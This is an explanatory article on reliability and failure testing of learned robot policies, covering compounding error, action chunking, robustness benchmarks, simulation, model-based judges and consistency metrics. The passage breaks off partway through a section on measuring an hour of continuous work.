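# Reliability engineering and graceful degradation for learned robot behaviour

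## What does reliability mean for a robot whose behaviour is learned?

Reliability engineering studies how often machines fail, why they fail and the consequences. It developed around parts that wear out, crack or burn through. Many robots now act through a policy instead of hand-written rules. A policy is a function, learned from data, that turns what the robot senses into what it does next. Policies control robot arms, humanoid robots and driverless cars. To make such a machine dependable, engineers have to make its learned behaviour fail less often and also provide for graceful degradation, so that after a fault or a loss of confidence the robot carries on with a smaller, defined set of abilities instead of failing outright.

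Suppose a robot arm is filmed unloading mugs from a dishwasher and setting them on a shelf without a mistake. An hour later the same arm, running the same software, closes its gripper just beside a mug and moves to the shelf empty. No motor has failed and no cable has come loose. Perhaps sunlight now falls across the rack, or this mug has a thicker handle. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) use a similar hypothetical missed grasp as a running example in *Physical AI*, a survey of the field. They point out that knowing the grasp missed is not enough to identify the cause: the robot's estimate of the cup's position may be out of date, the grip may not suit the cup, or the movement may come too late.

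The film is good evidence that the arm can do the task and very weak evidence about the next hundred mugs.

### Where the behaviour comes from

In imitation learning, people demonstrate a task, often by steering the robot themselves, and an algorithm fits the policy to the recorded pairs of observation and action. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, uses ordinary supervised learning to predict what the demonstrator did. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries actions, receives a score and learns to favour actions that scored well. As Foster, Block and Misra (2024) note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showing a robot how to grasp is often easier than writing a score that measures how good a grasp is. The strongest results in manipulation have so far come from demonstrations.

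That last judgement is from Agia's Stanford dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026). Agia considers vision-language-action models (VLAs) the most capable current manipulation policies. VLAs are large models that take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements.

Most such policies predict an action chunk, a short sequence of movements, and execute all or part of it before predicting again. Nearly every large robot policy since 2023 works this way, according to *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026). While executing a chunk, the policy runs open loop, meaning it does not react to what its cameras show.

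### Capability, reliability, robustness, safety

A robot is capable of a task if at least one rollout (one run of the policy from start to success, failure or timeout) succeeds. Reliability, in the classical definition, is the probability that a system performs its function under stated conditions for a stated time. A claim that a robot is "95% reliable" is therefore meaningful only with a stated task, operating domain (the conditions under which the robot has to work) and duration.

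Robustness is how much of that performance remains when conditions change. Agia lists changes that degrade the performance of current VLAs: the shape, position and look of objects, the lighting, the wording of the instruction, and incidental features of the scene. A policy that is reliable on one bench can therefore fail on another.

A safe robot keeps the risk of harm to people within stated limits, even when it fails. If it cannot finish its task, it ends in the minimal risk condition, a stable state with the lowest achievable risk. Reliability alone does not make a robot safe. An arm that errs once in a million movements may be unacceptable next to a person's head, even though it is more reliable than an arm that misses one grasp in ten over an empty table and hurts nobody. The two aims can also conflict. Gao and colleagues observe that fewer human interventions may lower costs, but that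 withholding necessary help can undermine safety.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which deals with AI agents and borrows from safety-critical engineering, divides the field differently. It treats reliability as the umbrella term for consistency, robustness, safety and predictability, which is whether a system can recognise that it is likely to fail. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) uses the same list and adds recoverability for systems that act on the outside world. It also gives the best reason for keeping safety separate from any count of failures, which is that most failures among AI agents are benign and a few are catastrophic. A single failure rate would count a dropped spoon the same as a crushed hand.

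### The classical tools and what they assume

The basic quantity is the failure rate λ, the number of failures per hour of running. Its inverse is the mean time between failures (MTBF), which engineers estimate by dividing total running time by the number of failures. If the rate is constant, the chance of surviving any short interval is the same however long the machine has already run, and multiplying those chances together gives the exponential model:

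R(t) = exp(−t/MTBF)

R(t) is the probability of running for a time t without failure. A machine with a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 100 hours gets through an eight-hour shift with probability exp(−0.08), or 92%. It gets through 100 hours with probability exp(−1), or 37%, so the MTBF is not a guaranteed lifetime. These figures assume a constant failure rate, which describes parts in mid-life, after early defects have appeared and before wear sets in. To account for wear, engineers use a failure rate that rises with age and replace the part before it wears out.

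In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the components and writes down how each could fail, what would follow, what could cause the failure and how anyone would notice. Many teams then score each failure's severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. A typical entry is "gripper pad wears smooth, mug slips, mug breaks", which leads directly to an inspection schedule.

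Both tools still work for a learned robot's motors, bearings and cameras, but they fit the policy badly. A policy does not wear out, and its parameters stay the same unless somebody retrains it. It fails on certain inputs, and it tends to fail again when they recur. Suppose the policy in the dishwasher example encounters one mug a minute and misses every glass mug but no ceramic one. In an office where one mug in a hundred is glass, its MTBF is 100 minutes. In a café that serves everything in glass, its MTBF is one minute. The MTBF depends on the situations the policy meets as well as on the policy itself, so a figure measured in one setting does not carry over to a setting with a different mix of situations.

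Familiar remedies are less effective for the same reason. Replacing the policy with an identical copy repairs nothing. Two independent pumps that each fail on one demand in a hundred will fail together on one in ten thousand, but two copies of the policy will miss the same glass mug, as will every other robot in the fleet that runs the same software. Because glass mugs arrive by the trayful, the failures come in bursts, which a constant failure rate does not allow for. An FMEA that lists "policy outputs wrong movement" also needs to identify which inputs cause it, but Agia warns that designers may find such failure modes difficult or impossible to anticipate.

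The exponential model is still useful where the mix of situations stays steady, because an average over many hours then predicts the next hours fairly well. Many policies also choose their actions partly at random, so a second try at the same mug may succeed. Robot developers often use a variant of mean time between failures called mean time between interventions (MTBI), which counts outside help instead of breakdowns. They use it alongside throughput, the number of tasks completed successfully per hour.

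### The arithmetic of long tasks

If a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. Fifteen steps at 99% each give 0.99¹⁵, or 86%. A hundred steps give 37%, as in the MTBF example, because a 1% risk repeated a hundred times also amounts to one expected failure. The robot needs a success rate of about 99.9% at every step to finish a hundred steps nine times in ten.

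Independence is a strong assumption, and the true success rate can be higher or lower than it predicts. Suppose that each of the 15 steps goes wrong in 1% of runs. If all the errors fall in the same runs, for example because the kitchen light was off, 99% of runs still succeed. If no run contains more than one error, 85% succeed. The 86% is therefore close to the bottom of the possible range, provided that the 99% success rate per step was measured during the full task.

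A step that works reliably in isolation often works less reliably in a sequence. For example, a developer tests each step from a tidy starting position, but in the real sequence the previous step has left the mug a little too near the edge of the shelf. Agia gives this as a main reason why chains of individually reliable behaviours fail, since each behaviour depends on how the one before it ended and nobody has modelled that dependence. Without such a model, no formula can give the chain's success rate from the rates measured in isolation.

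The product also assumes that one failed step ends the run. If the robot notices a failure and can try once more, and the second try is independent of the first, the success rate of a 99% step rises to 99.99%, and a run of a hundred such steps succeeds about 99% of the time. Few improvements to the policy would raise reliability as much. Independence is again doubtful, however, because the object that caused the first failure, such as a glass mug, is still in front of the robot on the second try.

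### Distribution shift and compounding error

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those it encounters in use. Some of it comes from the environment, such as sunlight on the rack, and the rest comes from the robot's own mistakes, through a process called compounding error. Demonstrators are good at the task, so their recordings rarely show a gripper three centimetres off course. When the policy makes a small error, the robot ends up in a situation with few examples in the recordings, where the policy's next prediction is likely to be worse and take the robot further off course.

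Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell put a bound on it in 2010, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate. Let T be the horizon, the number of decisions in the task, and let ε be the probability that the policy departs from the expert's choice in situations the expert would have reached. Each decision costs between 0 and 1. Then the expected total cost J satisfies

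J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The bound grows with the square of T because a first mistake can occur at any of T decisions, each with probability ε, and the policy may then get everything wrong for up to T further decisions. If ε is one in a thousand, the bound allows ten decisions' worth of extra cost over a hundred decisions. Over a thousand decisions, which take under two minutes at ten decisions a second, it allows the policy to fail throughout. The bound is tight, meaning that plain imitation does this badly on some problems.

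DAgger (dataset aggregation), the method introduced in the 2011 work, changes the training data. It starts with a policy trained on the expert's own runs. The policy then acts, the expert labels each situation the policy reaches with the right action, and the policy is retrained on all the data collected so far. After enough rounds, the data cover the situations that the policy brings about. The extra cost falls to roughly uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When mistakes are easy to correct, u is small and the extra cost grows linearly with T. But u can be as large as T if one mistake ruins the run, and the extra cost can then grow with the square of T.

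Ross and colleagues trained a simple steering policy for a racing game in which the track floats in space and the kart can fall off. More laps from the human expert did not help plain imitation, because the laps were nearly alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, using one lap of about 1,000 data points per round, the kart stopped falling off altogether after 15 rounds. In a Super Mario game, the imitator kept getting stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped from a distance and so never showed how to get free. DAgger requires an expert who can say what the right action would have been in any odd situation, which takes much more effort on a real robot than in a game.

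### What theory has added since

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid error that grows with the square of the horizon, even if it can query the expert as it goes. Foster and colleagues then showed that plain imitation achieves linear growth if the policy trains on the logarithmic loss (which penalises it according to how little probability it gave the expert's action), uses one function for every time step, and learns from a deterministic expert. If the total reward is also held to a fixed range, the error no longer depends on the horizon. The two results are consistent because quadratic growth remains when the policy may be a separate function at each step.

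The older bounds depend on how often the policy matches the expert exactly, but robot actions are continuous, and no learned policy reproduces a joint angle exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that the error can then grow exponentially with the horizon, even when the expert is smooth and deterministic and the physical system is stable, so that disturbances die out on their own. The proof constructs two systems that the demonstrations cannot tell apart. Each expert keeps its own system steady but would destabilise the other, so a learner that matches the demonstrations destabilises one of the two. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands ended up working better than every learned policy.

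That is a deliberately constructed worst case. Foster and colleagues saw no growth with the horizon in a simulated walking robot, which also had continuous actions. But the theorem rules out a general guarantee for simple policies trained on demonstrations alone, and for every kind of policy when the system is physically unstable.

Two ways to avoid this exponential growth in error have attracted most of the attention. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that action chunks prevent it if the system is stable when it runs open loop. Stable here means that two runs that start in different states and receive the same commands converge, with the gap after t steps at most C·ρᵗ times the initial gap, for constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1. A sufficiently long chunk then lets each error fade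 before the policy reacts to it, and the error over the whole run stays within a constant multiple of the training error, however long the task. The robot has to execute the chunk, since predicting one and using only its first movement does not help. Arms that take commands as gripper positions roughly meet the stability condition, because a fast low-level controller keeps pulling the arm to the commanded position.

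For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues change the demonstrations instead. In some of them, they add random noise to the expert's commands before they reach the robot but record the clean commands, so the data show how the expert gets back on course. Unlike DAgger, this needs only one round of data collection.

Lazzati and colleagues agree that chunks reduce compounding but dispute the reason. In their setting, with smooth deterministic dynamics, the error of a policy that decides one step at a time can grow as 2ᵀ over T steps, while chunks of length k limit it to (k+1)^(T/k). For a hundred steps and chunks of ten, that is about 10³⁰ against 3 × 10¹⁰, though both are too large to be useful as guarantees. The same improved bound holds for a delayed policy, which makes a fresh decision at every step from an observation k steps old. Old observations help because they date from before the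 errors accumulated. When the commands are absolute positions, as they are for many arms, the growth falls to T² for single steps and T²/k for chunks, so the 2010 bound is roughly right for those arms.

The experiments partly support them. On 90 simulated manipulation tasks, single-step policies succeeded 68.9% of the time, chunked policies 89.2% and delayed policies 94.0%. On a precise insertion task called Tool Hang, the figures were 28.0%, 75.2% and 51.6%, so delay explains only about half of chunking's gain on that task. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest to an averaging effect, because a chunked policy has in effect learned many predictors, one for each delay. Picking a delay at random at every step raised success on Tool Hang to 71.8%.

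In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) tested whether errors fade in robot tasks. Goyal disturbed a single action at thousands of points in twelve simulated manipulation tasks, replayed the remaining actions unchanged, and tracked the deviation over the next 24 steps. The error clearly shrank, by half or more, in at most 5.5% of states. It at least doubled in 3% to 31%, depending on the task and the source of the states, and in the rest it did neither by a clear margin. The error grew mostly in the first few steps and then levelled off, so over an eight-step window the share of states with clear growth was higher, at 40% to 85%.

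Letting the policy replan at every step often stopped the growth in deviations but seldom reversed it. A single independent researcher did this work in simulation, and it measures deviations, which do not necessarily make the robot fail its task. Still, it casts doubt on an assumption behind the guarantees for chunking, that the arm will absorb small errors by itself. Goyal recommends deliberately training recovery on disturbed states, because standard imitation does not reliably produce it.

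## Which situations break a learned policy, and how are they found in advance?

If an arm does not correct small errors on its own, developers need to know which changes in its surroundings cause them. Simulation provides the clearest evidence because a researcher can change one thing, for example the position of a camera, and leave everything else the same.

### Changes before the task begins

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, such as picking up a named tin of soup. By 2025 several VLAs succeeded on it more than 95% of the time. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) retested ten published models on the same tasks, changing one of seven factors at a time. The table shows success rates for two of the models, OpenVLA-OFT (a fine-tuned version of an open-source VLA) and π0 (from the company Physical Intelligence). The last column averages the published drops in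 success rate over all ten models.

| Factor changed | OpenVLA-OFT, success | π0, success | Average drop, ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% | – |
| External camera's position | 59.7% | 15.8% | 62 points |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% | 60 points |
| Image noise and blur | 76.7% | 79.4% | 40 points |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% | 30 points |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 30 points |
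| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 25 points |
| Background textures | 92.4% | 78.5% | 23 points |

A camera on the robot's wrist helps a great deal. The success rate of a version of OpenVLA-OFT without one fell to 16.8% when the external camera moved. The wrist camera also explains why some models coped well with new lighting, since its close-up view changes little when the lighting changes.

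The layout result combines two effects. For five of the models, including π0, adding extra objects to the table reduced performance only slightly. Moving the target object reduced it much more, and Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised where objects usually are.

The drop for reworded instructions is small mostly because models ignore the instruction. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success hardly changed on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks and fell sharply only on the group of long tasks. When they then asked for a different object in the same scene, for example tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero because the arm tended to carry on with the original task. A test that changes an input without changing the correct behaviour cannot distinguish a policy that copes with the change from one that ignores the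 input.

Scores have risen quickly since. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% across the LIBERO-Plus changes, 2.1 points above the best competitor, and 96.2% for new starting poses. It also reports that the method does not solve changed viewpoints or large rearrangements of the scene. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a model trained only on standard LIBERO reached 96.75% there and 80.03% on all 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants. It did much better than most of the 2025 models, but its failure rate still rose sixfold, from about 3% to 20%.

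### Changes while the arm is moving

Real scenes also change partway through a task. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measures how such changes affect performance in 8,000 simulated cases, most of them built from LIBERO-Plus scenes. Each case pairs an undisturbed rollout with a second one that repeats the same actions until the gripper comes near the object. One thing then changes permanently in the second rollout: the target or its destination moves, the camera shifts, the images become noisy, the lighting or colours change, clutter appears, or an obstacle blocks the way. Because the two rollouts are identical up to that moment, any difference in outcome comes from the change.

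All fourteen policies did worse after a change, with success rates falling by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. The paired design shows that these drops understate the share of successes each policy lost. MolmoAct2, the best policy after a change, solved 6,427 of the undisturbed cases. After the change, it failed 1,336 of those (20.8%) and solved 264 that it had failed before, so its success rate fell from 80.3% to 66.9%. SmolVLA had the smallest drop in points, but it had so few successes to begin with that this drop meant losing 56.1% of them.

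Moving the target or its destination lowered scores by 21 to 52 points, depending on the policy. Camera shifts and image noise lowered them by 13 to 50 points, changes of appearance and added clutter by 1 to 16, and an obstacle by 2 to 8. Individual policies depart from this pattern. For example, Fast-WAM fell from 43.4% to 0.3% when the images became noisy.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues compared camera shifts before and during a task on 1,000 cases and found that shifts during the task did less harm. A policy called X-VLA succeeded 68.2% of the time with the original view, 12.4% when the view shifted midway, and 1.3% when it started with the shifted view. In the midway runs, the arm had already moved close to the object before the view changed. But across three policies, there were also 84 cases in which a policy succeeded with either view throughout and failed only when the view switched.

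Having the policy observe more often did not eliminate the drop in success after a change. Tests varied the number of actions that four policies executed between observations, and in all 18 combinations success after a change was 11 to 23 points below undisturbed success. X-VLA did best when it observed least often.

### What failure looks like on real arms

Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, tested four policies on the SO-101, a cheap open-source arm with play in its joints. They trained each policy on 100 demonstrations per task and ran it 20 times on each of four tasks. Depending on the policy, moving a pen from left to right worked in 70% to 95% of runs, and packing several snacks into a box worked in 10% to 55%. No policy succeeded in more than 10% of runs at putting a pink block on a plate and removing the other blocks.

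Unstable grasps and loops in which the arm repeated a movement without making progress each appeared in more than 90% of failed runs for every policy. In 46% to 98% of failures, the robot carried on as if a failed step had succeeded, for example by moving an empty gripper to the box. Yu and Qiu say they gave each failure a single primary cause, but these shares add up to far more than 100%, so the categories evidently overlap. The figures therefore describe what tends to happen in a failed run, not what started it.

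The policies seldom recovered once a run had begun to go wrong. π0.5, the successor to π0, recovered from 8 of 26 such slips, and a VLA called Wall-X recovered from 8 of 39. SmolVLA and ACT, a smaller policy that learns each task from scratch, together recovered from 3 of 62.

Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025), in *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, looked for the first error in each failed run. They tested a two-armed robot on wiping dishes, putting a sponge in a pot, unzipping a bag and folding shorts, and also ran a few simulated tasks. Of 180 failures, 32% began with a bad approach or grasp, often off by less than a centimetre. Another 18% began with a release at the wrong time or place, 15% with the robot gradually losing track during a long task, and 10% with the robot doing something other than what the instruction asked. In one run, the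 robot was told to put the sponge in the pot and began wiping dishes instead. The rest began with problems such as misjudged depth and poor timing. Counting only the first error biases the results towards grasping, since nearly every task starts with a grasp. Still, both studies suggest that failures arise much more often from contact with the object than from misunderstanding the task.

Zhang, Qi and Zheng also confirmed on hardware that moving objects can break a policy. ACT's average success over the four tasks fell from 48.3% to 17.8% when they moved the objects, and to 5.5% when they also replaced them with unfamiliar ones. Under the same two changes, π0's fell from 72.3% to 66.8% and 58.5%. These figures may not be fully reliable, because several of the success rates behind them are odd-numbered percentages, and the stated 50 trials can produce only even ones.

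### From single factors to combinations

The simplest way to look for failures in advance is to change one factor at a time. The tester lists the factors that might matter, measures success in a standard scene, then changes each factor separately and measures again. A developer can use the results to decide what kind of data to collect, but not to predict what happens when factors change together, such as when the camera has moved and the light is also poor.

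Fei and colleagues propose a measure for such pairs. Let s₀₀ be the success rate with no change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with one change each, and s₁₁ the rate with both. Their measure is the covariance of the two changes among successful runs. Written out, it is zero exactly when

s₁₁ · s₀₀ = s₁₀ · s₀₁

which means that each change cuts success by the same factor whether or not the other is present. If a policy succeeds 95% of the time normally and 80% with either change alone, it should succeed 67% of the time with both (0.80 × 0.80 / 0.95). Anything lower means that the two changes make each other worse, and single-factor tests will be too optimistic.

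Testing every combination soon becomes impossible. Seven factors with five settings each give 78,125 scenes, before anyone varies the task.

### Searching for the worst case

Adversarial search focuses testing on situations where the policy is likely to fail. The tester describes scenes with adjustable parameters, such as object position, friction and brightness, and first runs a small number of tests spread across their full ranges. A simple model fitted to the results then estimates where success turns into failure, and the next tests concentrate along that boundary. *ROBOGATE* (2026) uses a two-stage search of this kind.

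The method needs a policy that sometimes works, because otherwise there is no boundary between success and failure to search for. ROBOGATE tested Octo-Small, a small open-source policy, on 68 scenarios, and the policy failed all of them, with 54 missed grasps and 14 collisions. Because it also failed the 20 ordinary scenarios, the labels "transparent object" and "low lighting" don't explain its failures.

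A search can also vary the instruction. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team (2025) generated pairs of scenes and requests that might lead a two-armed robot to act unsafely. A language model kept only pairs that contained a hazard, were ambiguous, and could not be judged from the picture or the request alone. An example is a request to pick up "the bottle" when several are in view and one is dangerous to handle. The team ran its policies on these scenes in simulation, then reproduced examples of the unsafe behaviour on the real robot.

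A search for scenes that break a policy can find real faults, but it does not measure how often they will occur, because it deliberately picks unusual scenes. In a simulator, it also tends to find places where the simulator is wrong, so someone has to reproduce each important failure on hardware before acting on it.

### Simulating the physics

Most of these searches need far more runs than a real robot can provide, so testers use a physics simulator, where they specify the shape, mass and friction of every object. At each time step, the simulator renders camera images, passes them to the policy, applies the policy's commands to a model of the arm, and computes the contacts and resulting motion. It can score the run from the objects' exact positions.

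Simulators are weakest at modelling contact, which is also where real policies fail most. Abuelsamen (2026) explains in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* that the equations change form every time a finger touches or releases an object, and that current simulators all give up some accuracy, robustness or speed to handle this. Simulated objects can sink slightly into the hand that holds them. A simulator may therefore correctly predict that an arm will reach for the wrong place but mispredict whether a marginal grasp will hold.

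Zhang, Qi and Zheng found that misaligned grasps and bad releases were the main kinds of failure both in simulation and on their real robot. But the simulated tasks used coloured cubes and a different arm, so the results don't show that these failures happen equally often in both.

Many simulated tests also reset the scene before every run, so they miss errors that carry over from one job to the next. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (Holiday Robotics, 2026) presents seven simulated industrial tasks that run job after job without a reset. The company has tried them with scripted movements but has not yet compared learned policies over long runs.

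### Learned simulators

A world model is a neural network that predicts what the cameras will show next from the current images and the robot's planned movements, so nobody has to build a physical model of each object. The Gemini Robotics team fine-tuned Veo 2, a video generator, on recordings from its robots. To test a policy, the team supplies the first frame from four cameras. The policy chooses its movements, the model generates the frames that would follow, and the policy uses those frames to choose its next movements. To test an unfamiliar scene, the team first edits the starting image, for example by adding a toy that was not in the training data.

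The team compared the simulator's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator accurately ranked eight versions of a policy on five tasks. Its predicted success rates rose with the real ones but were too low. A company can therefore use the simulator to choose between two versions, but not to promise a customer a success rate.

The team also used the simulator to predict which changes would most harm its best policy. It predicted that unfamiliar objects to pick up would do the most harm, followed by a coloured cloth in the background, and that soft toys lying nearby would do the least. Real trials gave nearly the same order. To measure ranking errors, the team found, for each condition, the largest difference in real success rate between it and any condition the simulator had wrongly ranked above or below it, then averaged these differences. The average was 0.06, or six percentage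 points. All the policies did so badly on unfamiliar objects that the simulator could hardly distinguish between them.

This is the strongest evidence here that tests in simulation predict failures on hardware. It is limited to eight-second runs, mostly picking and placing, and the tasks in the basic comparison resembled the simulator's training data. The ranking of factors should not be carried over to other robots, because background changes hurt performance least on average in LIBERO-Plus but hurt it more than clutter did on this robot.

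### Breaking the robot on purpose, and reading its logs

In fault injection, the tester disables or degrades a component during a run and checks whether the task still succeeds and, if not, whether the robot stops safely. Fei and colleagues did this by blacking out camera images. Success fell almost to zero when every image was black, but when only the external camera was black, three models still succeeded 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of the time using the wrist view.

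LIBERO-MAX includes image noise, which tests how a policy performs when a sensor is failing. The same cases can be used to test a repair. On 300 of them, cleaning up the images before they reached X-VLA raised its success rate from 40.7% to 47.7%, compared with about 67% without the noise.

The results on delay are harder to interpret because the delayed policies of Lazzati and colleagues had learned to act on old images. Their success is only weak evidence of how a policy trained without delay would handle a network fault that suddenly adds a tenth of a second. The SO-101 results are suggestive for a weak motor, since that arm is imprecise in all the ways a worn one would be, but nobody varied the wear. Holiday Robotics models motor heating and electrical limits, which would allow a controlled test. None of these experiments compares an injected fault with the same fault on a real robot,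 so they show which components a policy depends on but don't provide failure rates for the field.

Logs from working robots record real failures. A fleet operator can save the seconds around every intervention, emergency stop and repeated grasp, group similar events, and turn each group into a permanent test. Testing a new policy on these events requires rebuilding the scene in a simulator or on a bench, because the recorded images do not change when the new policy moves the robot differently. Logs cover only situations the fleet has already met, and they miss failures that nobody noticed, such as a part that looked properly seated but was not.

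### When a model marks the tests

Searches and logs can produce thousands of runs, and someone or something has to judge which ones succeeded. People scored the Gemini Robotics trials, but developers increasingly use a vision-language model to classify each run as a success or failure, based on the recording and the instruction.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how accurate these judges are. It collected 2,197 recorded attempts from fourteen public sources, twelve of which used real robots, and kept the original labels. Three quarters of the failures had happened naturally. It scored thirteen judges on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge recognises. Guessing scores 0.50, and the best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77 across the sources.

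The judges did well when the outcome was clear from which object had moved. On precise assembly, where success depends on contact that takes up a few dozen pixels, none scored above 0.60. Five models built to detect robot failures did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest. When the picture was ambiguous, the judge whose reasoning Navasardyan and colleagues examined tended to label the attempt a success, and more reasoning did not help. Cropping the recording to the relevant part raised the best judge's score by 2.3 points.

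Suppose a judge recognises 87% of successes and 67% of failures, an average of 0.77 with a bias towards success. If a policy succeeds in 95% of 10,000 runs, the judge catches 335 of the 500 failures and misses 165. It also wrongly fails 1,235 successful runs, so only about a fifth of the runs it flags for an engineer to review are real failures. The measured success rate is 84.3%. For a policy that succeeds 30% of the time, the measured rate would be 49%.

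In general, if a is the share of successes that the judge recognises, b the share of failures, and q the true success rate, then

measured rate = a·q + (1 − b)·(1 − q)

The measured difference between two policies' success rates is the true difference multiplied by a + b − 1, which is 0.54 here. Improving the policy's true success rate from 95% to 99% would remove four fifths of its failures but raise the measured rate by only about two points. More runs do not correct this, because every run is subject to the same bias.

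Solving the formula for q corrects it, but only if a and b hold for the task. The same Gemini model scored from 0.60 to 0.90 depending on the source of the recordings. The judge's accuracy may also differ between policies. If one policy drops parts on the floor and the other leaves them almost inserted, the judge will detect a larger share of the first policy's failures and may rank the two in the wrong order. Developers therefore need people to label a sample of runs from each policy and each task.

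### Why a fixed list runs out

A list of tests covers only the situations on it, even if every test is scored perfectly. That would be enough if rare situations together made up only a small share of what a robot meets. For example, if each kind of situation were half as common as the one before it, ten tests, one for each of the ten most common kinds, would cover 99.9% of everything the robot meets.

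Now suppose there are a million kinds of situation, and the k-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/k. This distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that each rare situation is very unlikely but there are so many that together they are common. The thousand most common kinds make up 52% of what the robot meets, ten thousand make up 68%, and a hundred thousand make up 84%. Each tenfold increase in testing adds only 16 percentage points. Nobody has measured the distribution for a household robot, but homes, kitchens and streets plausibly resemble this second case more than the first.

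A fixed list of factors also becomes less informative as developers train against it. Some of the rise in LIBERO-Plus scores is real progress, since the model in *RoboSeed* had no extra training for that test. But doing well on the benchmark's seven factors does not show that a policy can handle others. LIBERO-MAX took most of its scenes from LIBERO-Plus and added an eighth factor, and every policy lost at least 11 points.

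Coverage arguments can still support narrower claims. A developer can declare a set of factors and test every pair of settings from different factors. Seven factors with five settings each give 525 pairs, which a few dozen well-chosen scenes can cover. These tests are good at finding failures that need two conditions at once. One run per pair gives little evidence of the success rate, because the precision of that estimate depends on the number of runs.

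Engineers can also use field records to estimate the chance that the next situation will be of a kind not seen before. Under a rule that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, this chance is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. If 10,000 logged runs contain 300 kinds of situation that occurred only once, about 3% of further runs will bring a new kind. The estimate depends on how finely they sort situations into kinds, and it holds only while the robot keeps working in the same conditions.

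The most dependable way to avoid the rare situations that break a policy is to narrow the robot's operating domain. A robot in a windowless warehouse does not have to deal with low sun, and one that handles only one supplier's boxes does not have to deal with glass mugs. Driverless-car companies restrict where and in what weather their cars run for the same reason, although the cars still encounter roadworks and floods.

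## How do developers and deployers trade consistency against peak capability?

Narrowing a robot's operating domain makes it more consistent but limits what it can do. Developers and deployers face similar trade-offs when they set the robot's speed, pick a model and decide what counts as success. To compare the options, they need to measure what the robot can do at its best separately from what it does every time.

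### Once in ten tries, or ten times out of ten

Best-of-k success is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. All-of-k success is the probability that all k succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

best-of-k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

all-of-k = pᵏ

With p at 90% and k at 10, best-of-10 success is practically 100%, because all ten attempts fail only once in ten billion times. All-of-10 success is 35%. A company that films ten attempts and publishes the best one needs only a high best-of-10, but a factory that wants ten boxes packed in a row without a mistake needs a high all-of-10. This robot would make at least one mistake in about two out of three runs of ten boxes.

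Both measures are common in tests of software agents (language models that carry out tasks with tools). *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of coding agents, found that best-of-3 scores were two to three times as high as all-of-3 scores. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), which covers industrial maintenance, prefers all-of-k because industry expects consistent behaviour and retries are impractical. "Capability" means best-of-3 success in *SWE Atlas*, but the average success rate of a single run in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026).

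A tester who has made n runs and seen c successes can estimate both measures with formulas given in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a,

best-of-k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

all-of-k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If a robot succeeds in 18 of 20 runs, the estimated chance that it would succeed in all of 10 attempts is 24%. Raising the observed 90% success rate to the tenth power gives 35%, which is too high on average because a lucky test inflates the tenth power more than an equally unlucky one deflates it. The formulas assume that no attempt affects the next, so the scene has to be reset after every run, since a fumbled mug may have rolled behind the rack.

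Two robots with the same average success rate can also behave very differently. Suppose one mug in ten is glass and the rest are ceramic. One robot fails at random on one attempt in ten, whatever the mug, while another always picks up ceramic mugs and never picks up glass ones. Both succeed 90% of the time on average. If each robot tries to pick up every mug ten times, the first succeeds on all ten attempts with 35% of mugs and at least once with nearly all of them. The second succeeds on every attempt with the 90% that are ceramic and never with the rest, so retries would help only the first robot.

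If a policy's best-of-k success rate is higher than its single-run rate, it can already find solutions that it doesn't produce consistently, which is a reason to try training it further. However, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that best-of-k success neither predicts nor limits what the policy will achieve after training.

### An hour of continuous work

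Deployers mostly care how a robot performs over a working shift, in which it repeats a task and nobody tidies up between attempts. In *Habilis-β*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) propose measuring this. They work for Tommoro Robotics, which developed the model of the same name, a VLA small enough to run on the robot's onboard computer.

In their protocol, the robot repeats one task for a fixed time T, usually 3,600 seconds. If it exceeds the time limit for a cycle, or an operator has to stop it, that counts as an intervention, and someone resets the robot or the scene before the run continues. With N successful tasks and K interventions,

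tasks per hour = N / (T / 3600)

MTBI = T / K

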